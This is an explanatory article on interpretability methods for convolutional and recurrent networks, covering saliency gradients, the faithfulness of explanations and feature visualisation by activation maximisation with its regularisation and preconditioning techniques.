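# Feature visualisation and attention as explanations of convolutional and recurrent neural networks

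## What do convolutional and recurrent networks compute, and what would explain one of their decisions?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights. A training program sets these weights by running the network on examples, measuring the error and moving each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Nobody can tell from reading millions of weights why a network labelled one photograph "wolf" or one film review "negative".

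Convolutional networks process images, and recurrent networks process sequences such as sentences. Convolutional networks dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020, according to *Image Classification with CNNs* (2025), a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have since replaced both in most uses. Researchers developed feature visualisation and attention, two widely used aids to understanding networks, on these older architectures. Feature visualisation produces images that show what a chosen part of a convolutional network responds to. Attention, which researchers first added to recurrent networks for translation, gives each position in the input a share between 0 and 1, and many people read those shares as a record of what the model used.

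### Convolutional networks

An image enters the network as a block of numbers. In the lecture's example, the image is 32 pixels high and 32 wide, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue, or 3,072 in all. A filter is a much smaller block of weights, here 5 by 5 by 3. The network places the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each of the 75 weights by the number beneath it, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. The result is a single number that is high when the patch resembles the pattern in the filter.

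The filter then moves along by one pixel and the calculation repeats. A filter 5 pixels wide fits in 28 positions along a side of 32 pixels (32 − 5 + 1), so one filter produces a 28 by 28 map of responses, called a channel. Each number in the map is the activation of one neuron, and "unit" can mean either a single neuron or a whole channel. Six filters produce six channels, which the next layer takes as input, so its filters are six deep instead of three.

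The network applies the same filter at every position, so a pattern that moves across the image produces the same response in a new place. Reusing the filter also keeps the number of weights small. Ten filters of this size have 760 weights, including biases, while a layer that connects all 3,072 input numbers to ten outputs has 30,720.

Two simpler operations come between the convolutions. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces every negative activation with zero. Without a non-linear step like this, a stack of convolutions would be one linear function, however many layers it had. Max pooling shrinks each channel by keeping only the largest number in each small block. Li and colleagues give the example of a 4 by 4 grid with the rows [1 1 2 4], [5 6 7 8], [3 2 1 0] and [1 2 3 4]. Pooling in 2 by 2 blocks reduces it to the rows [6 8] and [3 4]. Because of pooling, small shifts of a pattern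 make little difference to the output.

A neuron in the first layer depends on a 5 by 5 patch of the image. Each further 5 by 5 convolution adds four pixels to the width of that patch, so a neuron in the third layer depends on 13 by 13 pixels, and pooling widens the area faster. Deeper neurons can therefore respond to larger structures, but they are also harder to inspect. The weights of a first-layer filter multiply pixel values, so a person can print them as a small colour picture, and many of these pictures show oriented edges or pairs of opposing colours. The weights of a deeper filter multiply the previous layer's outputs, so printing them gives no recognisable picture.

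At the end, one or more fully connected layers combine the last channels into one score per class, called a logit. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, suggest reading the logits as the evidence for each class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to 1 by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for wolf, husky and cat become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the husky logit drops to −1, the probability of "wolf" rises to about 0.84, although the evidence for a wolf has not changed. An explanation of a decision therefore has to specify whether it explains the logit or the probability.

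### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Each token starts as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in the token's position and 0 everywhere else. The network replaces this vector with an embedding, a much shorter list of numbers that training has adjusted so that words of similar meaning and function get similar lists.

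What makes the network recurrent is the hidden state, a vector that it carries from one step to the next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, write the update as

hₜ = g(U hₜ₋₁ + W eₜ)

where eₜ is the embedding of the current token, hₜ₋₁ is the previous hidden state, U and W are tables of weights, and g is a non-linear function such as ReLU. The same U and W apply at every step. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), in *Recurrent Neural Networks*, build a tiny case by hand, a network that outputs 1 whenever it has received two 1s in a row. Its hidden state needs only three numbers: the current input, the previous input and a constant 1. The output is the current input plus the previous one minus 1, or zero if that is negative. For the input 0 1 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 the network returns 0 0 0 0 1 1 0 0 1.

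The simplest way to classify a whole text is to pass the last hidden state to a small classifier that ends in a softmax. Another way is to average the hidden states from all positions. Attention is a version of this that uses a weighted average, with weights computed by the model.

The hidden state can in principle hold information from the first word to the last, but in practice simple recurrent networks lose it. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "The flights the airline was canceling were full", a model that predicts the next word has to give "were" a high probability. This depends on the plural "flights", even though the singular "airline" is much closer. Training adds to the problem because the error signal is multiplied once per step as it passes backwards, and it often shrinks to nothing. This is called the vanishing gradient problem.

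The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, deals with this by adding a second vector, the memory cell cₜ, and a set of gates. A gate is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current input and the previous hidden state. The network multiplies another vector by the gate, entry by entry, so gate values near 0 erase an entry and values near 1 leave it almost unchanged.

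cₜ = fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × gₜ

hₜ = oₜ × tanh(cₜ)

The forget gate fₜ scales the old contents of the cell, the add gate iₜ scales the new material gₜ, and the output gate oₜ controls how much of the cell reaches the hidden state. The function tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. With the forget gate near 1 and the add gate near 0, the cell can carry the fact that the subject is plural across "the airline was canceling" almost unchanged. Because the cell adds its old contents to the new material, the error signal also fades more slowly. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the gated recurrent unit (GRU) as a lighter version of the same idea. The GRU has fewer weights and no output gate.

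A network that reads from left to right has no information about the words still to come. A bidirectional encoder runs two recurrent networks over the sentence, one in each direction, and joins their hidden states at every position. This helps with most tasks in which the whole text is available from the start. It also makes the vector at the position of "flights" depend on every word in the sentence.

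### The gradient of an output with respect to the input

The same calculus that trains a network can measure how sensitive an output is to each part of an input. Take a toy network with two inputs, a and b, and the score

s = 3 × max(0, 2a − b)

At a = 1 and b = 0.5, the score is 4.5. Raising a by 0.01 increases the score to 4.56, a rate of 6 per unit of a. Raising b by 0.01 lowers it to 4.47, a rate of −3 per unit of b. The pair (6, −3) is the gradient of the score with respect to the input at that point.

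Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied this to image classifiers. They began with a linear score, in which each pixel has one fixed weight and the size of that weight measures the pixel's importance. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but a linear function approximates it near any one image, and the weights of that function are the gradient. One backward pass gives the gradient for every pixel. For each pixel, Simonyan and colleagues then took the largest absolute value across the three colours and drew the result as a saliency map. They interpreted the bright pixels as those where the smallest change would affect the class score most.

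That reading holds only for small changes. In the toy network at a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, the quantity inside the brackets is negative, so the score and the whole gradient are zero. But raising a to 0.3 would raise the score to 0.3, so a zero gradient does not establish that an input is irrelevant.

### Three questions about a decision

Molnar's *Learned Features*, a chapter of a book on interpretable machine learning, discusses a network that mislabels a photograph of a husky in the snow as a wolf. Someone who asks for an explanation could be asking about the network in general, such as what a certain channel responds to across all the images it might receive. The answer might be "snow". They could also be asking which parts of this photograph raised the score for "wolf", or how the label would change if the photograph were different, for example whether it would have been "husky" if the dog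 had been standing on grass.

An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others, though people often confuse them. A channel may respond to snow and still have almost no influence on the wolf score. A map that highlights the background does not show whether its whiteness, its texture or something else in the same pixels mattered. A change in the label when the snow is removed is good evidence that the snow mattered, but it does not identify which channels carried its effect.

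Feature visualisation aims to show what a unit responds to in general. The usual technique, activation maximisation, searches for the input that makes the unit's activation as high as possible, independent of any particular photograph or decision. Attribution scores how much each part of one input contributed to one output. Olah and colleagues make the same distinction, but note that the vocabulary was so unsettled that some researchers had used "feature visualization" to mean attribution. Researchers usually treat attention weights as a form of attribution. Jain and Wallace (2019) observe in *Attention is not Explanation* that researchers often present these weights, at least implicitly, as the relative importance of the inputs.

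Attention is usually compared with attribution scores computed in other ways. One of these is gradient importance, the size of the gradient with respect to each pixel or word. For text, Jain and Wallace compute the gradient with respect to the 1 in each word's one-hot vector and take its absolute value. This is a slightly odd quantity because a gradient describes the effect of a small change, and a text can't contain slightly more or less of a word.

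Leave-one-out importance avoids that oddity. It is the change in the output when the model is rerun with one word removed. Jain and Wallace measure the change as half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new probabilities. If deleting "waste" from a review lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises that of "positive" from 0.1 to 0.4, the word's importance is 0.3. The counterpart for images is occlusion, which means masking part of the picture and measuring how far the predicted probabilities move. Xu, in *Recurrent Neural Networks (RNN)*, credits this method to Zeiler and Fergus.

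Both are forms of ablation, which means removing or zeroing part of a model or an input to see what changes. Ablation can also target the inside of the network, for instance by setting one channel to zero and recording what happens to the wolf score. It answers the "what if" question directly, but only for the specific change made.

Gradients and leave-one-out scores need not agree. In the toy network at a = 1 and b = 0.5, setting a to zero changes the score by 4.5 and setting b to zero changes it by 1.5, a ratio of three to one. The ratio of the gradients is two to one. Leave-one-out scores also fail when inputs duplicate each other. If a classifier returns "negative" whenever a review contains either "terrible" or "awful", and a review contains both, deleting either word alone changes nothing, so both words score zero even though together they determine the output. Jain and Wallace concede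 that neither gradients nor leave-one-out scores are enough to interpret a network, but use them because it is at least clear what each one measures.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can persuade people without being true of the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. In the paper's example, a judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in this case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

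Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore doesn't test whether it is faithful, because if they already understood the model, they would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would perform better, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

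Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat-map over the input, including an attention map, as a testable claim about which parts mattered more. Erasing the parts that the map ranks highest should change the decision, while erasing the lowest-ranked parts should not. They hold models with supposedly built-in interpretability to the same standard, and cite attention as a case where that reputation had come into doubt. The erasure test has its own weakness, because heat-maps assume that each part of the input contributes independently of the rest, and the review with "terrible" and "awful" violates that assumption.

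Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so a critic can always find an input on which the two differ, and collecting such counterexamples teaches little. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or type of input. A method might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering. They leave open how to measure the degree of faithfulness, and without such a measure there is no agreed threshold for "sufficiently faithful".

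## How does activation maximisation make an image of what a unit responds to?

Activation maximisation keeps the network's weights fixed and uses gradients to change the image, whereas training uses gradients to change the weights.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, gave the method its name and its usual mathematical form. They wanted pictures for units beyond the first layer, where printing the weights no longer helps. Researchers could already search a dataset for natural exemplars, which are real images that strongly activate a unit, but Erhan and colleagues saw no clear way to decide how many to keep or to work out what they had in common. It is also hard to tell which part of an exemplar the unit responds to. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, give the example of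 a unit that responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch. From the photograph alone, we can't tell whether the bird or the branch caused the response.

Erhan and colleagues therefore dropped the restriction to real images and posed an optimisation problem:

x* = arg max h(x) subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here h(x) is the unit's activation for the image x, and "arg max" means the x that makes h(x) largest. The norm ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, and ρ is a fixed number. The activation used is the weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus its bias, before any non-linear step. This choice matters in networks with ReLUs, because a unit whose output is zero also has a zero gradient, which would give the search no direction in which to change the image.

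### The linear case

For example, a first-layer unit with inputs a and b, weights 3 and 4, and no bias has an activation of 3a + 4b. Without a limit on the norm, there is no best image, because doubling both inputs doubles the activation. With the norm fixed at 1, the image (1, 0) gives an activation of 3, (0, 1) gives 4, and an equal mixture of the two gives about 4.95. The best image points in the same direction as the weights, so dividing (3, 4) by its length, 5, gives x* = (0.6, 0.8), with an activation of 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5.

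For a unit in the first layer, activation maximisation produces an image of the unit's filter, scaled to the permitted size. This also holds for a filter with 75 weights. People already obtained these pictures by printing the first layer's weights.

Gradient ascent reaches this answer step by step. The gradient of 3a + 4b is (3, 4) everywhere. From (1, 0), a step of 0.1 times the gradient leads to (1.3, 0.4), and rescaling to norm 1 gives about (0.96, 0.29). This raises the activation from 3 to 4.04. The next step raises it to 4.56, and further steps bring it closer to 5.

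### What changes in a deep network

In a deep network, the gradient depends on the current image because different ReLUs are active for different images. The search can therefore end in different places depending on where it starts. For example, a unit that computes max(0, a) + 0.8 × max(0, −a), where a is the brightness of one pixel relative to the average, responds when that pixel is unusually bright or unusually dark. If the image has a fixed norm of 1 and one other pixel, which doesn't affect the unit, a search that starts at a = 0.1 climbs to a = 1, where the activation is 1. A search that starts at a = −0.1 stops at a = −1, where the activation is only 0.8. It cannot leave this lower peak because gradient ascent only moves in directions that increase the activation.

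Erhan and colleagues expected to find many such peaks. They studied two kinds of network with three hidden layers, neither of them convolutional. One was a deep belief network, whose layers each learn a statistical model of the layer below. The other was a stack of denoising autoencoders, which learn to restore corrupted inputs. They trained the networks on 2.5 million distorted handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and 100,000 patches of natural images of 12 by 12 pixels. They started every search from random pixel values between 0 and 1, rescaled the image to the dataset's average norm after each step, and stopped when the activation no longer rose by much.

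Erhan and colleagues ran nine searches per unit from different random starts. Most ended in roughly the same pattern, with similar activations. They found this surprising and suggested that either they had been consistently lucky or the activation of most units in these networks had a single peak. They also showed each finished image to all the other units and found that it mostly activated the unit it was made for.

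When the patches were made modestly larger, at 20 by 20 pixels, the searches no longer converged on one pattern. Erhan and colleagues suspected that the method had worked because digits and tiny patches are simple, though they hoped convolutional networks would make it work on larger images.

### From hidden units to classes

Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, after training on 1.2 million images. They maximised the score of a whole class instead of the activation of a hidden unit, and replaced the fixed norm with a penalty:

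arg max S(I) − λ‖I‖²

S(I) is the class score for image I, and λ sets the strength of the penalty, known as L2 regularisation. In the linear example, 3a + 4b − λ(a² + b²) is largest at (3, 4) divided by 2λ. Setting λ to 2.5 gives (0.6, 0.8) again, while 0.5 gives (3, 4). Changing λ alters the contrast of the image but not its pattern. This does not hold exactly in a deep network, where changing the contrast can switch ReLUs on or off.

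The network was trained on images with the average training image subtracted, so an all-zero input represented that average. Simonyan and colleagues started each search from this input and added the average back at the end. Each resulting image combined several aspects of a class rather than showing a single object, as a photograph would.

### Choosing what to maximise

The method works for any quantity that has a gradient with respect to the image. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues list five. In the table, x and y give the position, z is the channel and k is the class.

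| Objective | Quantity to maximise | What the image shows |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | layer[x, y, z] | A pattern that one filter responds to at one position |
| Channel | layer[x, y, z], added up over all positions | The same filter's pattern across the whole image |
| Whole layer (DeepDream) | The squares of all activations in the layer, added up | Whatever the layer already responds to, exaggerated |
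| Class logit | The score for class k before the softmax | Evidence for the class |
| Class probability | The softmax output for class k | Evidence for the class, or against its rivals |

Olah and colleagues made most of their images with the channel objective. The DeepDream objective squares activations, which gives more weight to those that are already strong. The gradient of a² is 2a, so it is twice as large for an activation of 4 as for an activation of 2.

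The choice between logit and probability matters because a class's probability can rise when only another class's logit falls, as in the earlier wolf and husky example. Suppose a classifier has only these two classes, and an image has logits of 2 for "wolf" and 1 for "husky". Either raising the wolf logit to 4 or lowering the husky logit to −1 alone increases the probability of "wolf" from 0.73 to 0.95. Logits of 0 for "wolf" and −3 for "husky" also give 0.95, even though the evidence for a wolf has fallen.

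Simonyan and colleagues maximised logits for this reason. They also tried probabilities and got poor images, which they took as confirmation. But the poor images have another possible cause. Nguyen and colleagues write out the gradient of the probability s of class i, where a stands for the logits:

∂sᵢ/∂x = sᵢ (∂aᵢ/∂x − Σⱼ sⱼ ∂aⱼ/∂x)

The factor sᵢ at the front is tiny at the start of a search (0.001 with 1,000 equally likely classes), so the image barely changes. Maximising the logarithm of the probability removes this factor but keeps the rival classes in the formula. Nguyen and colleagues report that this works well, which suggests that the rival classes are not the whole problem. But Olah and colleagues found that a similar reformulation seemed no better than the raw probability, so the cause of the poor images remains unsettled.

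An image that maximises the logit for "hartebeest" is likely to also activate "impala" strongly, because the two antelopes look alike. Someone who wants to know why a network chose "wolf" over "husky" could therefore end up with a picture of features that the two classes share.

### Why the plain search produces noise

On a large convolutional network, a search with no constraint on the image usually produces nothing recognisable. Nguyen and colleagues started from a random image and maximised the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a widely used classifier. The network labelled the final image "bell pepper", but to a person it looked like noise. Such images are full of high frequencies, meaning rapid changes between neighbouring pixels.

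Starting the same search from a photograph can produce an adversarial example, an image that looks almost unchanged but receives a completely different label. In one well-known case, a network labelled a slightly altered photograph of a school bus "ostrich". Both results depend on the very large number of inputs. A colour image of 227 by 227 pixels contains 154,587 numbers. Suppose a linear unit gives each of them a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. Raising the numbers with positive weights by 1 on a scale of 255, and lowering the others by 1, would be practically invisible but would increase the activation by about 1,546. Deep networks behave almost linearly over short distances, and *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) cites this as an explanation for why so many unnatural images produce extreme activations.

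Linearity explains why an invisible or meaningless pattern can work, but not why the gradient favours fine-grained ones. It favours them partly because of how networks shrink their channels. Many convolutional layers use a stride of 2, so the filter moves two pixels at a time. If the filter is 3 pixels wide, neighbouring positions overlap by one pixel, so the filter covers every second pixel in a row twice and the others only once. In two dimensions, it covers some pixels four times as often as others. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) showed in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* that this unevenness creates a checkerboard pattern in the gradient as it passes backwards. In the extreme case, a filter 1 pixel wide with a stride of 2, only a quarter of the layer's inputs receive any gradient through it. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time*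 (2023) points to such layers in the widely used ResNet50.

Max pooling has a similar effect. If a block contains the activations 1, 1, 5 and 6, only the 6 affects the output, so only the 6 receives a gradient. Average pooling would give each of the four an equal share. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) found that the high-frequency content of a ResNet50's gradient rose sharply at each max-pooling layer, and that replacing max pooling with average pooling reduced it. An untrained network showed a similar trend, so training cannot be the main cause. They were studying attribution maps, but activation maximisation follows the same kind of gradient. They also found that a gradient without its high frequencies predicted the effect of small changes to the image almost as well as the full gradient, so much of the fine pattern carries little information about the network's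 output.

Yosinski and colleagues tentatively suggest that the learned weights are an additional cause. They measured an average activation of 90 for the five first-layer edge filters with the lowest frequencies, compared with 5.4 for the five with the highest. A second-layer unit may therefore need larger weights on the high-frequency filters to use both kinds of information. The gradient passes back through those same weights, which would amplify fine detail.

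The link between these patterns and adversarial examples is also not fully established. Odena and colleagues speculate that if some pixels affect the output far more than their neighbours, small changes to those pixels could have disproportionately large effects, but they did not test this. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that nobody fully understands why the patterns form.

### Penalising rough images

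Most remedies add a regulariser, a penalty or constraint that keeps the image from filling with noise. The general form is

x* = arg max [a(x) − R(x)]

where a(x) is the activation and R(x) is large for images that look unnatural. Simonyan and colleagues' L2 penalty is one example. It discourages extreme pixel values, but it treats each pixel separately and so does little against flicker between neighbours.

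Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, penalised the flicker directly. They were reconstructing photographs from a network's activations, a closely related problem, and used a measure called total variation:

R(x) = Σ [(xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢ,ⱼ)² + (xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢ,ⱼ)²]^(β/2)

The sum compares each pixel with its neighbours to the right and below. For a single row of pixels and β = 1, it adds up the absolute differences between neighbours. The alternating row 0 1 0 1 0 has a total variation of 4, while 0 0 1 1 1, with one edge, has a total variation of 1.

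When the exponent β is 1, the sharp edge 0 0 1 and the gradual ramp 0 0.5 1 both receive a penalty of 1. With this setting, Mahendran and Vedaldi found isolated spikes in their reconstructions at the points where the network samples the image. When β is 2, the edge's penalty is still 1 but the ramp's is only 0.5. The spikes disappeared, but the edges looked washed out.

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, applied the penalty to activation maximisation and added a limit on pixel intensity. They also asked 13 people unfamiliar with the research to compare reconstructions made with no, weak and strong regularisation, and to choose the one whose content was easier to understand. Some regularisation was always preferable to none, and for the deepest layers people favoured strong regularisation. This is evidence that regularisation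 makes the images more plausible, in the sense of easier to read, but not that it makes them more faithful to the network.

Yosinski and colleagues used a more flexible scheme. Instead of subtracting a penalty, they applied a small correction r to the image after each gradient step of size η:

x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x)

Yosinski and colleagues tried four corrections. The first multiplied all pixels by a number slightly below 1, which has the same effect as an L2 penalty. The second blurred the image, replacing each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. The third set pixels with small values to zero, and the fourth did the same to pixels that contributed little to the activation. To estimate a pixel's contribution without rerunning the network for every pixel, they multiplied its value by its gradient for each of the three colours, added the results and took the absolute value.

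They then tried 300 random combinations of settings and picked four combinations by looking at the resulting images. The combination used for most of their published images shrank the pixel values by 0.01% at each step, blurred the image every four steps with a width of one pixel, and set no pixels to zero. Because people chose the settings by looking at the images, how recognisable the images are is weak evidence about the network.

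Blurring and total variation suppress real edges and fine textures along with the noise, so the image for a unit that responds to thin stripes may be misleadingly smooth. A bilateral filter, which blurs mainly between pixels of similar colour, reduces this problem somewhat. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns more broadly that hand-designed rules may introduce biases from outside the network. Other researchers have replaced these rules with models trained on real photographs, which makes the same concern stronger.

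### Moving the image during the search

Another remedy changes the image's position at every step. Jitter means shifting it by a few random pixels before the network processes it. Mahendran and Vedaldi write the goal as an average over shifts τ, which for activation maximisation becomes

x* = arg max E[a(shift(x, τ))] − R(x)

E denotes the average. Nobody computes it in full. Each step simply draws a new shift, and the average emerges over many steps.

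Jitter counters the checkerboard pattern by moving the grid of favoured pixels at each step. Suppose a filter 1 pixel wide is applied directly to the image with a stride of 2. At any one position, three quarters of the pixels receive no gradient. Shifts of 0 or 1 pixel horizontally and vertically give four positions, and across these every pixel receives a gradient equally often. Odena and colleagues observed severe artefacts in DeepDream images when the network stayed at a fixed position, and milder ones when the position changed at every step. In Mahendran and Vedaldi's images for the class "tree frog", jitter produced larger and crisper structures.

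Small random rotations and changes of scale extend the idea. A noise pattern that depends on exact pixel alignment loses its effect when the image turns by 3 degrees, but an eye or a wheel still activates the unit. Unlike blurring, these transformations do not penalise sharp edges.

Recent work still uses both kinds of remedy. *SALVE* (2025) combines an L2 penalty, total variation and random transformations to visualise features from a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Probing the Probes* (2025) visualises directions in activation space that stand for concepts such as "boat" or "horse". Plain optimisation often produced high-frequency artefacts there too, so the paper used random rotation, scaling and cropping to counter them.

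### Searching in different coordinates

Preconditioning also changes how the search moves, but leaves the objective alone. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, from slow changes across the whole picture to fast changes between neighbouring pixels. In natural images the slow waves are much stronger. Olah and colleagues therefore adjusted the strengths of the waves instead of the pixels, and rescaled them so that all frequencies had equal energy. This makes steps along the fast waves small compared with steps along the slow ones.

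Two neighbouring pixels, a and b, are enough to see the effect. Describe them by their common brightness u and their contrast v:

a = u + 0.25v

b = u − 0.25v

Suppose the gradient reaches only the first pixel, as can happen with a strided layer, so it is 1 for a and 0 for b. An ordinary step of size 0.1 raises a by 0.1 and leaves b unchanged, which begins a checkerboard. In the new coordinates, the gradient is 1 for u and 0.25 for v. A step of 0.1 raises u by 0.1 and v by 0.025, so the two pixels rise almost together, a by about 0.106 and b by about 0.094.

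Colours need separate treatment, because red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together in photographs. Olah and colleagues measured these correlations in the training set and used a standard calculation, the Cholesky decomposition, to find a matrix that turns three independent numbers into colours with the same correlations. The search adjusts the independent numbers.

Preconditioning changes how fast the search moves in each direction, and therefore which peak it is likely to approach. It does not rule out any image, since a large enough v still produces strong contrast between the two pixels, and the peaks of the objective stay where they were. Olah and colleagues could not decide whether the technique only speeds up the search or also acts as a regulariser. Ordinary ascent kept improving when they gave it exponentially more steps, which suggests that it was merely slow. Yet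 with all other regularisers switched off, preconditioning still seemed to reduce the noise. Whichever explanation is right, the images looked considerably better and developed faster with preconditioning.

### Making several different images

A single image can give too narrow an idea of what a unit responds to. Repeating the search from other random starts often doesn't help, because the results tend to look alike, as Erhan and colleagues had found on small images. Olah and colleagues instead optimised several images together, with an objective that favoured differences between them.

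Their measure of difference comes from research on artistic style. For each image they compute a Gram matrix, a table with one entry for every pair of channels i and j in a layer:

Gᵢⱼ = Σ layer[x, y, i] × layer[x, y, j], summed over all positions x, y

An entry is large when both channels are strongly active in the same places. The diversity term then compares the tables of every two images a and b:

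C = −Σ cos(Gₐ, G_b), summed over all pairs with a ≠ b

The cosine is 1 when two tables are proportional to each other and 0 when they are orthogonal. The search maximises C together with the activations of all the images.

The Gram matrix sums over positions, so moving a pattern across the image does not increase the reward. For example, suppose a layer has two channels, and two images activate only channel 1, equally strongly, one on the left and the other on the right. Their Gram matrices are identical, so the cosine between them is 1. The Gram matrix of an image that activates only channel 2 has a cosine of 0 with either of them.

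For one unit in GoogLeNet, an image classifier, a single generated image showed eyes and downward curves, as if the unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads. The diverse images included one with upward curves and some without eyes, which suggested that the unit responded to fur texture instead. The natural exemplars were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon with a similar colour and texture. For other units, the diverse images showed unrelated things, such as animal faces and cars.

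Olah and colleagues warn that the diversity term can also introduce unrelated details, such as eyes, and make images differ in unnatural ways. A detail that appears in only one of several images may therefore come from this term, and comparing the images with natural exemplars is a useful check.

### The complete procedure

The steps below follow the settings in *Feature Visualization*, with the diversity term as an option.

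1. Take a trained network, keep its weights fixed and choose an objective, such as the activation of one channel added up over all positions.
2. Start from random noise, stored as the strengths of Fourier waves in three decorrelated colour components.
3. Turn these numbers into an image by rescaling each frequency, reversing the Fourier transform and mixing the components into red, green and blue.
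4. Add 16 pixels of padding on each side and shift the image by up to 16 pixels at random. Scale it by a random factor of 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05 and rotate it by a random whole number of degrees between −5 and 5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels and crop the padding.
5. Run the network on the result and compute the objective. When making several images at once, add the diversity term.
6. Pass the gradient back through the network, the transformations and the colour and Fourier conversions to the numbers from step 2.
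7. Change those numbers in the direction that raises the objective, using Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each number, with a learning rate of 0.05.
8. Repeat steps 3 to 7 until the search has made 2,560 updates, drawing new random transformations each time.
9. Convert the final numbers into an image without the random transformations, and compare it with the unit's natural exemplars.

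## How can the images be kept close to real photographs without hiding what the network does?

A weak regulariser leaves noise in the image, and a strong one may add content unrelated to the unit. Suppose a unit responds to black and white stripes, but the search can only produce realistic photographs. The image will probably show a zebra on grass, and a viewer may conclude that the unit detects zebras. Researchers call built-in knowledge of what real images look like a "prior", whether it is a simple rule or a trained model.

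Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, measured this trade-off on FlexiViT, a transformer image classifier. When they cropped the image at random and added noise during the search, their class images reached a logit of 5.05. Without cropping and noise, the logit rose to 11.7, but the images moved further from real photographs of the class. The distance, computed from activations in the network's intermediate layers, rose from 618 to 707.

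### Searching the input of an image generator

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a second network as the prior. This generator, G, takes a list of numbers y, called a code, and outputs an image. The search keeps both networks fixed and changes only the code:

ŷ = arg max [h(G(y)) − λ‖y‖]

Here h is the activation of the unit under study. Its gradient passes back through the image and the generator to the code. The penalty is small (λ = 0.005). The method also keeps each number in the code within a range based on real images.

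Two members of the team had earlier trained the generator to rebuild photographs from the activations of fc6, the first fully connected layer of CaffeNet. Training rewarded images that resembled the original and produced similar activations. It also rewarded images that another network could not tell apart from real photographs.

Such a prior can hide what a unit responds to. Suppose a generator turns a single number y into an image of two equal pixels, (y, y), and the unit has weights 3 and −1. Among all images of norm 1, the one that activates the unit most is about (0.95, −0.32), with an activation of 3.16. The best the generator can produce is (0.71, 0.71), with an activation of 1.41. Both pixels in that image are equally bright, so it doesn't show that the unit responds to contrast between them.

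The real generator produced images that looked almost like photographs. Nguyen and colleagues argue that if the image for "lawn mower" contains grass, we can be more confident that the unit has learned to use the grass. But lawn mowers usually stand on grass in photographs, so the generator may have added the grass. Replacing it with gravel and measuring the activation again would test this more directly.

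The generator also affected the layout of the images. Generators built on convolutional layers produced repeated fragments, while the fc6 generator produced coherent scenes. This is probably because each number in a convolutional code controls only a small region, so nothing in the code determines whether the picture contains one robin or four. Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless attribute the coherent structure to the network under study, not to the generator.

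The same generator worked well for a network that classified 205 types of place and had nearly the same architecture as CaffeNet. The images were worse for GoogLeNet, and worse still for a 50-layer ResNet. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this is because these architectures differ too much from CaffeNet, or because their depth weakens the gradient. Either way, a blurrier image for one network is not evidence that it has learned a vaguer feature.

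### Fixing the strength of each wave

Fel and colleagues avoided generators because nobody can separate a generator's contribution to an image from that of the network. Their method, MACO, starts from the description of an image as a sum of Fourier waves. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets where its crests fall. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled dataset, and lets the search change only the phases:

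φ* = arg max E[a(τ(F⁻¹(r e^(iφ))))]

The fixed magnitudes are r and the phases are φ. F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image, τ is a random crop with added noise, and a is the activation.

One reason for this design is that people recognise objects mainly by phase. Another is that when Fel and colleagues applied the older Fourier method to a vision transformer, the images had far too much high-frequency energy, which they did not see with older networks such as VGG.

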